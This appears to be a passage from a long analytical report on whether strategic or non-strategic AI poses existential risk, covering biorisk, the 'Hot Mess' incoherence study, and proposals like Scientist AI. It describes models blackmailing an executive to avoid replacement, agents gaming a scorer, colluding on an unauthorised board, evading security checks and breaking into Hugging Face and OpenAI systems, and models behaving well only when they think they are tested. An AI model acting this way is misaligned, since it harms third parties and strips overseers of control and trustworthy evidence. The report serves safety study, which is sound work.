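If good designs are already easy to find, as von Csefalvay suggests for chemical weapons, even a perfect tool adds little. If design is the main obstacle, the same tool could help a lot. Either way, it can't raise the chance above 6.25%, because the other steps still have to succeed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

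The calculation also leaves out intent. The researchers who ran the drug-discovery demonstration had the skill to design toxic molecules but no wish to hurt anybody. Few people want to kill on a large scale, and fewer still have the training, money and patience to do it. A narrow tool doesn't supply the motive, and it may still take an expert to use it well. At a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants worried that general-purpose models would help a wider range of people, while others thought specialised tools might extend what sophisticated actors could do.

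Evidence on how much AI helps in practice is mixed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available and found no immediate risk from either language models or biological tools, but it also found many of the studies speculative or weak in method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a later experiment in which general-purpose AI without safeguards gave people substantial help with stand-in tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier experiments had found little or no effect. Researchers use stand-in tasks because testing the real ones could be dangerous or illegal, but the results don't show how many people could finish a weapon. These experiments also tested general-purpose models, so they aren't evidence about narrow tools.

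Governments can intervene by controlling the physical materials a plan requires, whether a person or a machine made the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a US policy, released in November 2026, on companies that make DNA to order. Anyone who receives federal funding for life-science research must buy from certified suppliers, which check the customer and the order. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Screening may also miss some dangerous AI-designed sequences. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND recommends nine measures, including controls on information and materials and better preparation for outbreaks, which might deter attackers by making an attack less effective.

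Investigators also have to recognise a harmful project, which may look like ordinary research. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic found people bypassing its biological safeguards, including restrictions on which regions could use its models. Anthropic said these people were working scientists and didn't claim that they intended harm. People can evade controls for many reasons, so evidence of concealment doesn't establish that someone is planning harm, and a real attacker could take advantage of that.

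### How much can one person direct?

A machine that needs a person for every strategic decision can act only as fast as that person can decide. Suppose an officer can make one such decision every five minutes, and each system needs one every hour. The officer can then direct 12 systems. A thousand officers could direct 12,000, but any of them might reveal the plan to outsiders.

If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the plan in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that n people keep it secret for the year is 0.99ⁿ:

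| People who know the plan | Chance it stays secret for a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real groups can do better by telling most members only what they need to know, and a government may not need secrecy if it has enough force. Still, attention and trust seriously limit anyone who wants to take over the world with machines that can't plan. Taking and keeping power requires a long series of decisions about rivals, allies and unexpected events.

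Destroying things may need far fewer decisions than taking over. NotPetya's attackers didn't have to direct each infection, and somebody who released a contagious pathogen wouldn't have to direct its spread. Limited human attention therefore offers more protection against a human-directed takeover than against mass killing.

An AI agent could also make some of the person's decisions. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, examines agents that operate biological tools. Tests suggest that agents can already select and use several of these tools. The combination may be risky even if neither the agent nor the tool appears dangerous when assessed separately, and an agent might bypass the tool's built-in safeguards. The Forum therefore recommends testing them together.

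The tool would remain narrow, but the planner would be partly or wholly a machine, which makes the case more like the strategic systems that concern Carlsmith. A person could create this situation deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that someone might, out of malice or because they believed it was right, instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

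### Would humanity recover?

Even a terrible attack might leave enough people and knowledge to rebuild. The modified paperclip story rules out recovery by assuming that the owner gains permanent control. That would be an existential catastrophe by this report's definition, because humanity would lose its freedom to shape the future even if one person kept theirs. But the story doesn't explain how the owner would keep control.

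Extinction would be difficult to cause. A pathogen would have to reach isolated communities and spread despite every attempt to contain it, and its makers would have to accept the risk of dying too. An attack could kill many millions of people without causing extinction.

Permanent rule is a more plausible goal for somebody who wants power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Reflex systems could replace some of them. A face-recognition program can help find dissidents without having a strategy, and an autonomous weapon can fire on a crowd that soldiers might sympathise with and refuse to shoot. A small group might then be able to control a population that would once have overthrown it.

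However, someone would still have to respond to new forms of opposition, maintain the machines and decide who rules next. If the rulers gave these jobs to AI, they would need strategic systems. Otherwise, their rule would depend on every later generation doing the jobs well enough. The Kim family has held power in North Korea since 1948, but it has never had to control the whole world, and other states have supported it.

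## How recent AI models fail: wrong aims or inconsistency

Developers already sell AI agents that could do some of a ruler's planning. When one of these agents does something nobody wanted, it may have competently pursued a wrong aim, or it may have been inconsistent. An agent with a wrong aim should go wrong in the same direction every time, like the electrical grid system in Carlsmith's example, which keeps favouring town A. An inconsistent agent might make unrelated mistakes, which could still cause an accident but are unlikely to add up to a seizure of power.

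### Measuring a hot mess

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears of a paperclip-making superintelligence assume it would be "supercoherent", with everything it did serving one goal. He wrote that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet are a "hot mess" who undermine themselves and change their objectives. He also ran a survey in which one group of people ranked various AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group ranked as more intelligent.

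A survey of impressions says little about how AI models behave. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore tried to measure coherence directly, in a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme that Sohl-Dickstein helped to write up. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

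error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 0 and three models answer the question many times:

| The model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| −3 or 3, equally often | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 or 5, equally often | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4/13, or about 0.31 |

The first two models have the same total error, but one repeats a single mistake and the other errs in both directions. The third always errs in the same direction, by varying amounts.

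Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They used a version of the formula that works with probabilities for the multiple-choice questions, and recorded which automated tests each software fix passed.

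### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions, in every model and kind of task tested. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time the researchers asked it about being disconnected.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the result. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those that took more reasoning than usual and those that took less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. They found the same pattern in longer and shorter attempts at the same software repair.

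*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one could do so for any of them. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied mistakes because of how the questions work, whichever model answered them. This objection matters less for predicting how models will fail than for understanding what is going on inside them, because long real-world tasks probably also offer many ways to go wrong.

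The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate across difficulty levels, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues suggest that these models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a blogger called RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of skill rather than a wrong aim, so we can learn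 little from the experiment about models that do have a wrong aim.

Developers can reduce variance by averaging several answers. Averaging four independent answers from the model that answers 1 or 5 reduces the variance from 4 to 1 and the error-incoherence from 0.31 to 0.1, but leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini. They note, however, that an agent acting in the world often can't take an action several times and average the results.

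### From inconsistency to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

One problem with this inference is that error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it doesn't show how large the systematic error is. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but it hardly makes any errors, and he sees no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests. Error-incoherence can even rise while systematic error grows. If a model's bias² and variance are both 1 on a short task but 4 and 12 on a long one, error-incoherence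 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the systematic part of the error, bias², has quadrupled.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would still prefer the model in RobertM's example. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, he would expect that goal to vary between copies and over time. He apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post, which the team then revised, but defended the paper.

The comparison with industrial accidents is also misleading. The Boeing flight-control program MCAS would push the nose down every time it received the same false reading, and Knight Capital's old trading function made the same mistake thousands of times. Both would have an error-incoherence of about 0. A strategist can have good reason to be unpredictable. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, as a poker player does when bluffing. Error-incoherence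 measures whether mistakes repeat or vary, and reflex and strategic systems can both make either kind, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

The choice of tasks also limits what the result shows. A model gains nothing from money, allies or deception when it answers a multiple-choice question about chemistry. RobertM adds that a model hiding its real aims would behave well during the tests, so researchers would measure only its honest mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model fits his framework, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. That is true once the model starts acting on its aims, but Hägele and colleagues could measure only what the models did on their benchmarks.

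The models were also the leading ones of summer 2025, and developers have since released much more capable agents.

A weaker version of the inference is still defensible. One commenter who defended the paper argued that a very capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way, because it would know the best route to that goal. If a system fails in many different ways, that is some evidence that it has no such goal. Even this commenter thought the paper gives "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

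Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and they make an exception for badly chosen ones. They expect a capable model trained on a badly chosen objective to pursue it consistently, and they recommend more work on preventing this. A common example is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

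Other experiments gave models a reason to act strategically. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of e-mail at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

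The models often wrote out why a blackmail threat would work before making it. They almost never misbehaved when nobody planned to replace them and their instructions didn't conflict with the company's plans. Telling them not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. The models seem to have chosen blackmail for its consequences, though they may also have been continuing a familiar plot from the human writing they were trained on. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no similar case in real use.

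The experiment also reveals something odd about error-incoherence. Score each run 1 if the model blackmails the executive and 0 if it doesn't, so that the right score is 0. If it blackmails him with probability p, then

bias² = p²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = p² + p(1 − p) = p

error-incoherence = 1 − p

At a blackmail rate of 96%, the error-incoherence is 0.04, so the blackmail counts as almost entirely systematic. But Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was probably a test, compared with 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. At 6.5%, the error-incoherence is about 0.94, so the same conduct would count as mostly inconsistent.

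A model that carried out a careful plot in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99. If the plot did irreversible damage, that one run could be enough to cause serious harm. One of the paper's co-authors acknowledged in a reply under RobertM's post that they had measured only whether errors agree across runs, not whether the errors within a single run fit together. We would need the second measurement to recognise a plan.

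### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but many of them found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

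The main model was an internal prototype not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also says that the models ran with reduced safeguards. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

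It began when agents were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents looked for another way to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the required proof without breaking in. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed at once. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they had imagined.

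The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues about this scorer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that many were, but that this was usually not their main reason. The table shows the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
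|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model sorted these motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

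The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering and the first complied, but the hacking continued. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

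No published account reports deaths or losses large enough to count as serious harm in this report's sense. But the incident is direct evidence that AI agents can pursue an unwanted aim together for days. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. Hägele and colleagues tested models that answered independently, whereas these agents read one another's messages, so the two findings don't conflict. When one agent made a discovery, hundreds could copy it. Inconsistency between agents may offer little protection if they can communicate, because the group can keep whatever works.

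### How much of it was planning?

The agents' reaction to the imagined scorer looks like planning. Submitting the proof was the obvious next step once they had it, but they held back because of a description they had read, even though the message board gave them no example of an agent failing this way. The simple model-free learner from the left–right example would have had to submit the proof and fail before learning not to.

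Some agents also compared consequences explicitly. One decided against an experiment that might have revealed how the scorer worked, after estimating the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the experiment would help at less than 5%. Another, which coordinated hundreds of agents, supported the Hugging Face attack partly because the company's systems might have been connected to the test. Its support seemed to fade after other agents found no connection, much as a rat may stop pressing a lever when it no longer wants the food. But the transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time.

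Two-thirds of the agents in the table showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. But this is close to the explanation that worries Carlsmith.

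Other parts of the record don't fit a strategist seeking power for itself. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. Many had little time left or believed they had already failed, but at least one agreed to give up a large remaining budget. The agents were planners, but their strategic awareness was patchy. They put much more effort into deceiving the automated scorer than into hiding from people, who could have stopped them all. They gave misleading descriptions to some of the files they sent to Hugging Face and looked for ways around automatic security checks, but the investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid human attention.

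Their planning was also often poor. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others predicted system resets from very little data and were wrong. Hägele and colleagues would expect scattered mistakes like these in long tasks. The agents made them while their overall effort kept the same direction.

That direction may have come from trained habit. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the intrusion, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 6 July OpenAI erased the messages on an earlier board. It launched new agents the next day, and by the evening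 of 8 July they had created new messages. These agents had no old messages to copy, so either training had inclined them to do this or they had worked out the idea again.

An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, and some took on a role in it almost as soon as they found the board. This behavior seems closer to habit than to planning. The investigators didn't examine the training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

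Chasing a score could also be a habit. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argued that language models had broadly human-like goals because they learned by imitating people. It also warned that reasoning models might lose some of this resemblance, because developers reward them for correct answers that a computer can check. A model rewarded for passing the check may learn to pursue a pass even when the task is impossible. It would then pursue the pass out of habit and plan how to get it. This also fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly chosen training objectives. The intrusion therefore supports their advice to worry about reward hacking, although it did not resemble an AI being distracted by poetry.

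The incident was a weak test of whether such agents would resist being stopped. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and some noticed they had lost access and decided to wait. Others spent that day gaining administrator access to a system inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the intrusion into its infrastructure continued after that, but the investigators didn't study this later period.

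An experiment could separate habit from planning more clearly. Researchers could give new agents the same impossible tasks, telling some that the scorer accepts any correct proof and others that it has already recorded their result and nothing they do can change it. Agents that planned only to get a pass should submit the proof in the first case and give up in the second. Agents that kept working on the scorer in either case would be acting more like the rats that kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. Researchers could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with the prototype that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to research.

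## Would building only non-strategic systems be safer?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could plan, so one response is to build AI that does useful work without acting strategically. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this while keeping most of the system's intelligence. Eric Drexler would remove its long-term goal, Richard Ngo would remove its connection to the real situation, and Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would remove any preference about what happens.

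### Many services instead of one agent

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without building a single agent that does everything. They would use many separate services, much as they already use one program to translate a document and another to find a route. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could eventually cover almost any task. Each would have a bounded task and limited time and resources. If engineers were designing a bridge, one service might propose plans and another might check them for flaws, but the engineers would decide what to build.

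Drexler doesn't exclude planning, since a service that designs bridges may have to plan. He removes the lasting goal that one system would pursue across many tasks. This reduces the reason to seek power, because power usually takes time to pay off. Suppose a system completes one unit of work per hour. It could instead spend c hours getting hold of extra computers, which would multiply its speed by r. By a deadline of H hours it completes H units without the computers and r(H − c) with them, so getting them is worthwhile only if

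H > rc / (r − 1)

If the computers take 10 hours to get and double the system's speed, getting them helps only if the deadline is more than 20 hours away, so a service with an 8-hour deadline has no reason to get them. If getting them took only one hour, the service would have a reason to do it for any job longer than two hours. The calculation also assumes that nothing after the deadline matters to the system, which training might fail to achieve.

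Another difficulty is that dividing work among many systems offers little protection if the systems can join up again, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents involved apart. They had broader abilities than most of Drexler's services would need, so the incident doesn't refute him.

### A planner for hypothetical questions

In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested a planner that answers only hypothetical questions. A user describes a situation and a goal, and the system writes a plan that would lead from one to the other. It would treat a question about a fictional kingdom the same way as one about a real city. The planner still has a model of the world and searches through consequences, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in its own situation.

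Yudkowsky agreed that the idea makes sense and that such a planner would be somewhat less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce one. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it didn't produce people who care only about that. Rewarding good answers to hypothetical questions might likewise produce a system with some other aim.

His larger objection was that the danger lies in the structure of planning. If somebody describes the real world to the planner and asks for a plan, it does what a dangerous planner would do, without any internal change. Suppose it ranks plans for building a new kind of machine only by their chance of success. An honest plan has a 90% chance, and a plan that deceives the engineers who carry it out has a 95% chance. The planner will choose the deceptive plan even if it has no goal of harming anybody, because its ranking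 gives no weight to honesty.

Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said one line of code could remove it by passing the plan to something that executes it. Developers already turn language models into agents in much the same way. People who read the plan first might catch a dangerous step, but the plans they most needed help with would also be the hardest for them to check.

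Ngo replied that a plan may be partly cooperative and partly adversarial toward the people who carry it out. He didn't think anybody could neatly separate the two parts, but he thought one could be much larger than the other. Training might produce a system that puts 99% of its effort into solving the problem and 1% into manipulating people. Developers could also limit the system to a short outline, which would leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that even 1% could be lethal in a system able to design advanced nanotechnology, unless it was too little to complete a single thought about killing the operators. He added that a plan's danger depends on how much the system had to understand to find it, not on its length.

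Ngo's reply works best for systems of moderate ability. He and Yudkowsky agreed that AI already outperformed people at some tasks without being able to attempt a takeover, but they disagreed about how long this would last as systems improved. Ngo argued that evolution shaped people much more for gaining power than for doing science, so an AI trained with the opposite emphasis might become an excellent scientist well before it was good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought the two abilities had too much in common for that. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, since a system that learns one will be able to do the other unless somebody takes special care to prevent it.

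### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. It divides agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A fully paralysed person may be very intelligent but have almost none.
- *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has this property because it prefers winning to losing.

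The paper claims that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers people fear from agents, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. The system it proposes, *Scientist AI*, keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. It can only give the probability that an answer is true, and its training is meant to give it no preference about what happens next. The lack of preference is a backup in case the limit on its actions is incomplete.

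The system has two components. A *world model* proposes theories to explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. If D is the data and T a theory that takes L bits to write down, a standard way to set the weight is

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(D | T)

so each extra bit halves a theory's weight unless it makes the data more probable. An *inference machine* then answers a question X by averaging what the theories imply about a possible answer Y:

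P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories both fit the data and have equal weight. Under one, a new drug has a 60% chance of causing serious harm, and under the other it has no chance. The system should report 30%. Ordinary training could produce a system that relies on either theory, so the system might confidently report that the drug is safe.

In principle, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system can't choose between answers according to their effects. A neural network can only approximate that probability, though. The paper argues that more computing power would make the approximation more accurate, so the system would become safer as it became more capable. But researchers have tried the underlying methods only on fairly short theories within particular domains.

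A prediction can also change what it predicts. For example, an election forecast might persuade people not to vote. The paper suggests asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence, so that it can't make a forecast come true by publishing it.

It also discusses the separate option of letting an AI have goals but keeping it narrow. Developers could train it on data from one domain and limit its actions to that domain, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. Such an AI would be a local planner, and it might be safe enough if it were too limited to escape control, although several narrow agents could collude.

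### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* dates the launch to 3 June 2025, and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers.

LawZero's most detailed account of why the design should be safe is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out two main requirements for training. Under the first, if a newspaper in the training data says that a bridge is safe, the system should learn that the newspaper made this claim and treat the bridge's safety as an open question. It would then try to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The second requirement is *consequence invariance*,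 which means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. Training would therefore not reward the system for flattering people, which a system rewarded for pleasing answers could learn to do.

A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It uses the system's own predictions to compare the probability of harm if it gives the answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds it, p₀. It withholds the answer if

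ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

is above a threshold. This scale has an odd effect. A rise from 1% to 2% scores 0.70, and a rise from one in a million to two in a million scores 0.69, but a rise from 50% to 60% scores only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first two answers and release the third, which adds by far the most risk. Developers might therefore want a limit on the absolute increase as well.

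The central argument is that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers. If this took 20 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Real errors may not be independent, because one gap in the data could cause many of them. Bengio and colleagues use a more careful argument, which assumes that training doesn't systematically favour dangerous combinations of errors. They leave out harm from ordinary mistakes, and they define safety relative to what the data support, so the guardrail may miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

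They specify what labelling the data has to achieve but don't give a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on top of the predictor, and that LawZero is now researching such agents. In late 2026 LawZero's research page listed papers but no Scientist AI that people could use. Bengio told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the Hugging Face intrusion had made him expect serious problems sooner. LawZero had therefore shifted to shorter-term work to show that developers can train AI in ways that don't almost always teach it to hack its rewards.

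Scientist AI partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. A planner that ranks plans by their chance of success may include deception if deception helps. An honest predictor has no reason to deceive, and people could ask it whether another system's plan would deceive them. But to predict what a brilliant criminal would do next, it would have to work out a good criminal plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. Another copy of Scientist AI could block dangerous requests, but somebody who controlled the software could remove that check.

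The guarded system compares the consequences of answering with those of staying silent, so it isn't purely a reflex system either. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect. If that code used the predictions to choose actions affecting people and power, the whole system could be strategic. Their design would make the planning easier to see, which is an advantage, but wouldn't always remove it.

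### Can tools compete with agents?

Even if some developers build only tools, others may build agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents can act without waiting for a person, and they can learn better because they choose which data to collect, how long to think and which other programs to use.

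The first advantage can be large. If an AI takes one minute per step and a person takes four minutes to check each one, a 60-step job takes five hours with checking and one hour without. But unchecked mistakes can lose money. Suppose checking costs $200 per job and prevents a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000. The expected loss is only $100, so a firm saves money by dropping the checks. If the possible loss is $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000 and the firm should keep the checks, unless somebody else would bear the loss. The economic case for agents therefore depends partly on who pays for accidents.

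Events in 2025 and 2026 support Branwen's prediction about what companies would build. The Singapore Consensus described a sharp rise in agent deployment, and TIME reported that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents. In January 2026, Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

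The evidence for agents' advantage in learning is less direct. TIME describes how developers reward models for a series of actions that solves a programming or mathematics problem. During 2024, the best score on a test of real software engineering problems rose from 2% to 71.7%. Branwen would expect this, but other parts of the models also improved that year, and a test score can overstate practical skill.

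Bengio calls the supposed need for agents a false choice, and scientific research is a good test of this claim. The similarly named AI Scientist is an agent that carries out a research project from first idea to finished paper. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that one of the agent's papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, and that *Nature* published the research on the system in March 2026. This shows that agents can do some research by themselves, but not that they do it better than scientists who use a good predictor.

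*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that predictions are enough to design experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment with a 50% chance of a positive result under both theories would teach us nothing about which is right. An experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under one theory and a 10% chance under the other would provide, on average, about 0.53 of the 1 bit of information needed to settle the question. A simple program could make this comparison, and a person could then run the experiment. But a laboratory that wanted faster results could let the program run the experiments too, which would make it an agent. The pressure Branwen describes therefore affects the users of a tool as well as its developers.

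The spread of agents doesn't show that they are better for every job, and agents often use narrow tools. It shows only what companies choose when others share the risk. As in the example of the 100 firms, companies might all be better off with restrictions that none would adopt alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise argues that global coordination is the only way out of the race, and suggests that countries might agree more easily if they could get most of the benefits safely.

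### Safeguards for each kind of system

If people built only reflex systems, they would not face an AI that looked for ways around their controls. This would remove the main route to existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument. It would do much less to prevent serious harm. A trading program could still lose a fortune in minutes, a self-copying program could still spread faster than people could delete it, and people could still come to depend on a harmful system or use one as a weapon.

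Both kinds of system therefore need safeguards, but a strategic system needs more of them.

| Safeguard | For any system | Also needed for a strategic system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Try realistic situations, including broken sensors and reactions from other systems | Evidence that it doesn't behave well only because it is being tested |
| Limits on authority | Cap what it can spend, move or launch | Stop it from gaining authority through hacking or persuasion |
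| Circuit breakers | Halt it automatically when it passes a limit | Keep the breaker out of its reach |
| Access rules | Control who can use or copy it | Control which networks and other AI systems it can reach |

Testing is where the two kinds differ most. If a reflex system fails in a fraction f of situations, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A system that fails once in a thousand times has only a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that a system fails less often than that, provided the tests resemble real use.

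Suppose a strategic system misbehaves only when it believes it isn't in a test, and it mistakes a test for real use with probability q. Its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ, however badly it would behave later. If q is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If q is 0.01%, it has a 97% chance, so passing them is almost no evidence that it's safe. More tests of the same kind would help much less than tests that are harder to recognise.

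In his interview with CBS News, Bengio compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while using detectors to catch them speeding. The drivers learn to slow down near the detectors, and clever ones might hack the detectors. He would prefer a driver who believes that God is always watching. But such a driver may still want to speed, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to have no such wish.

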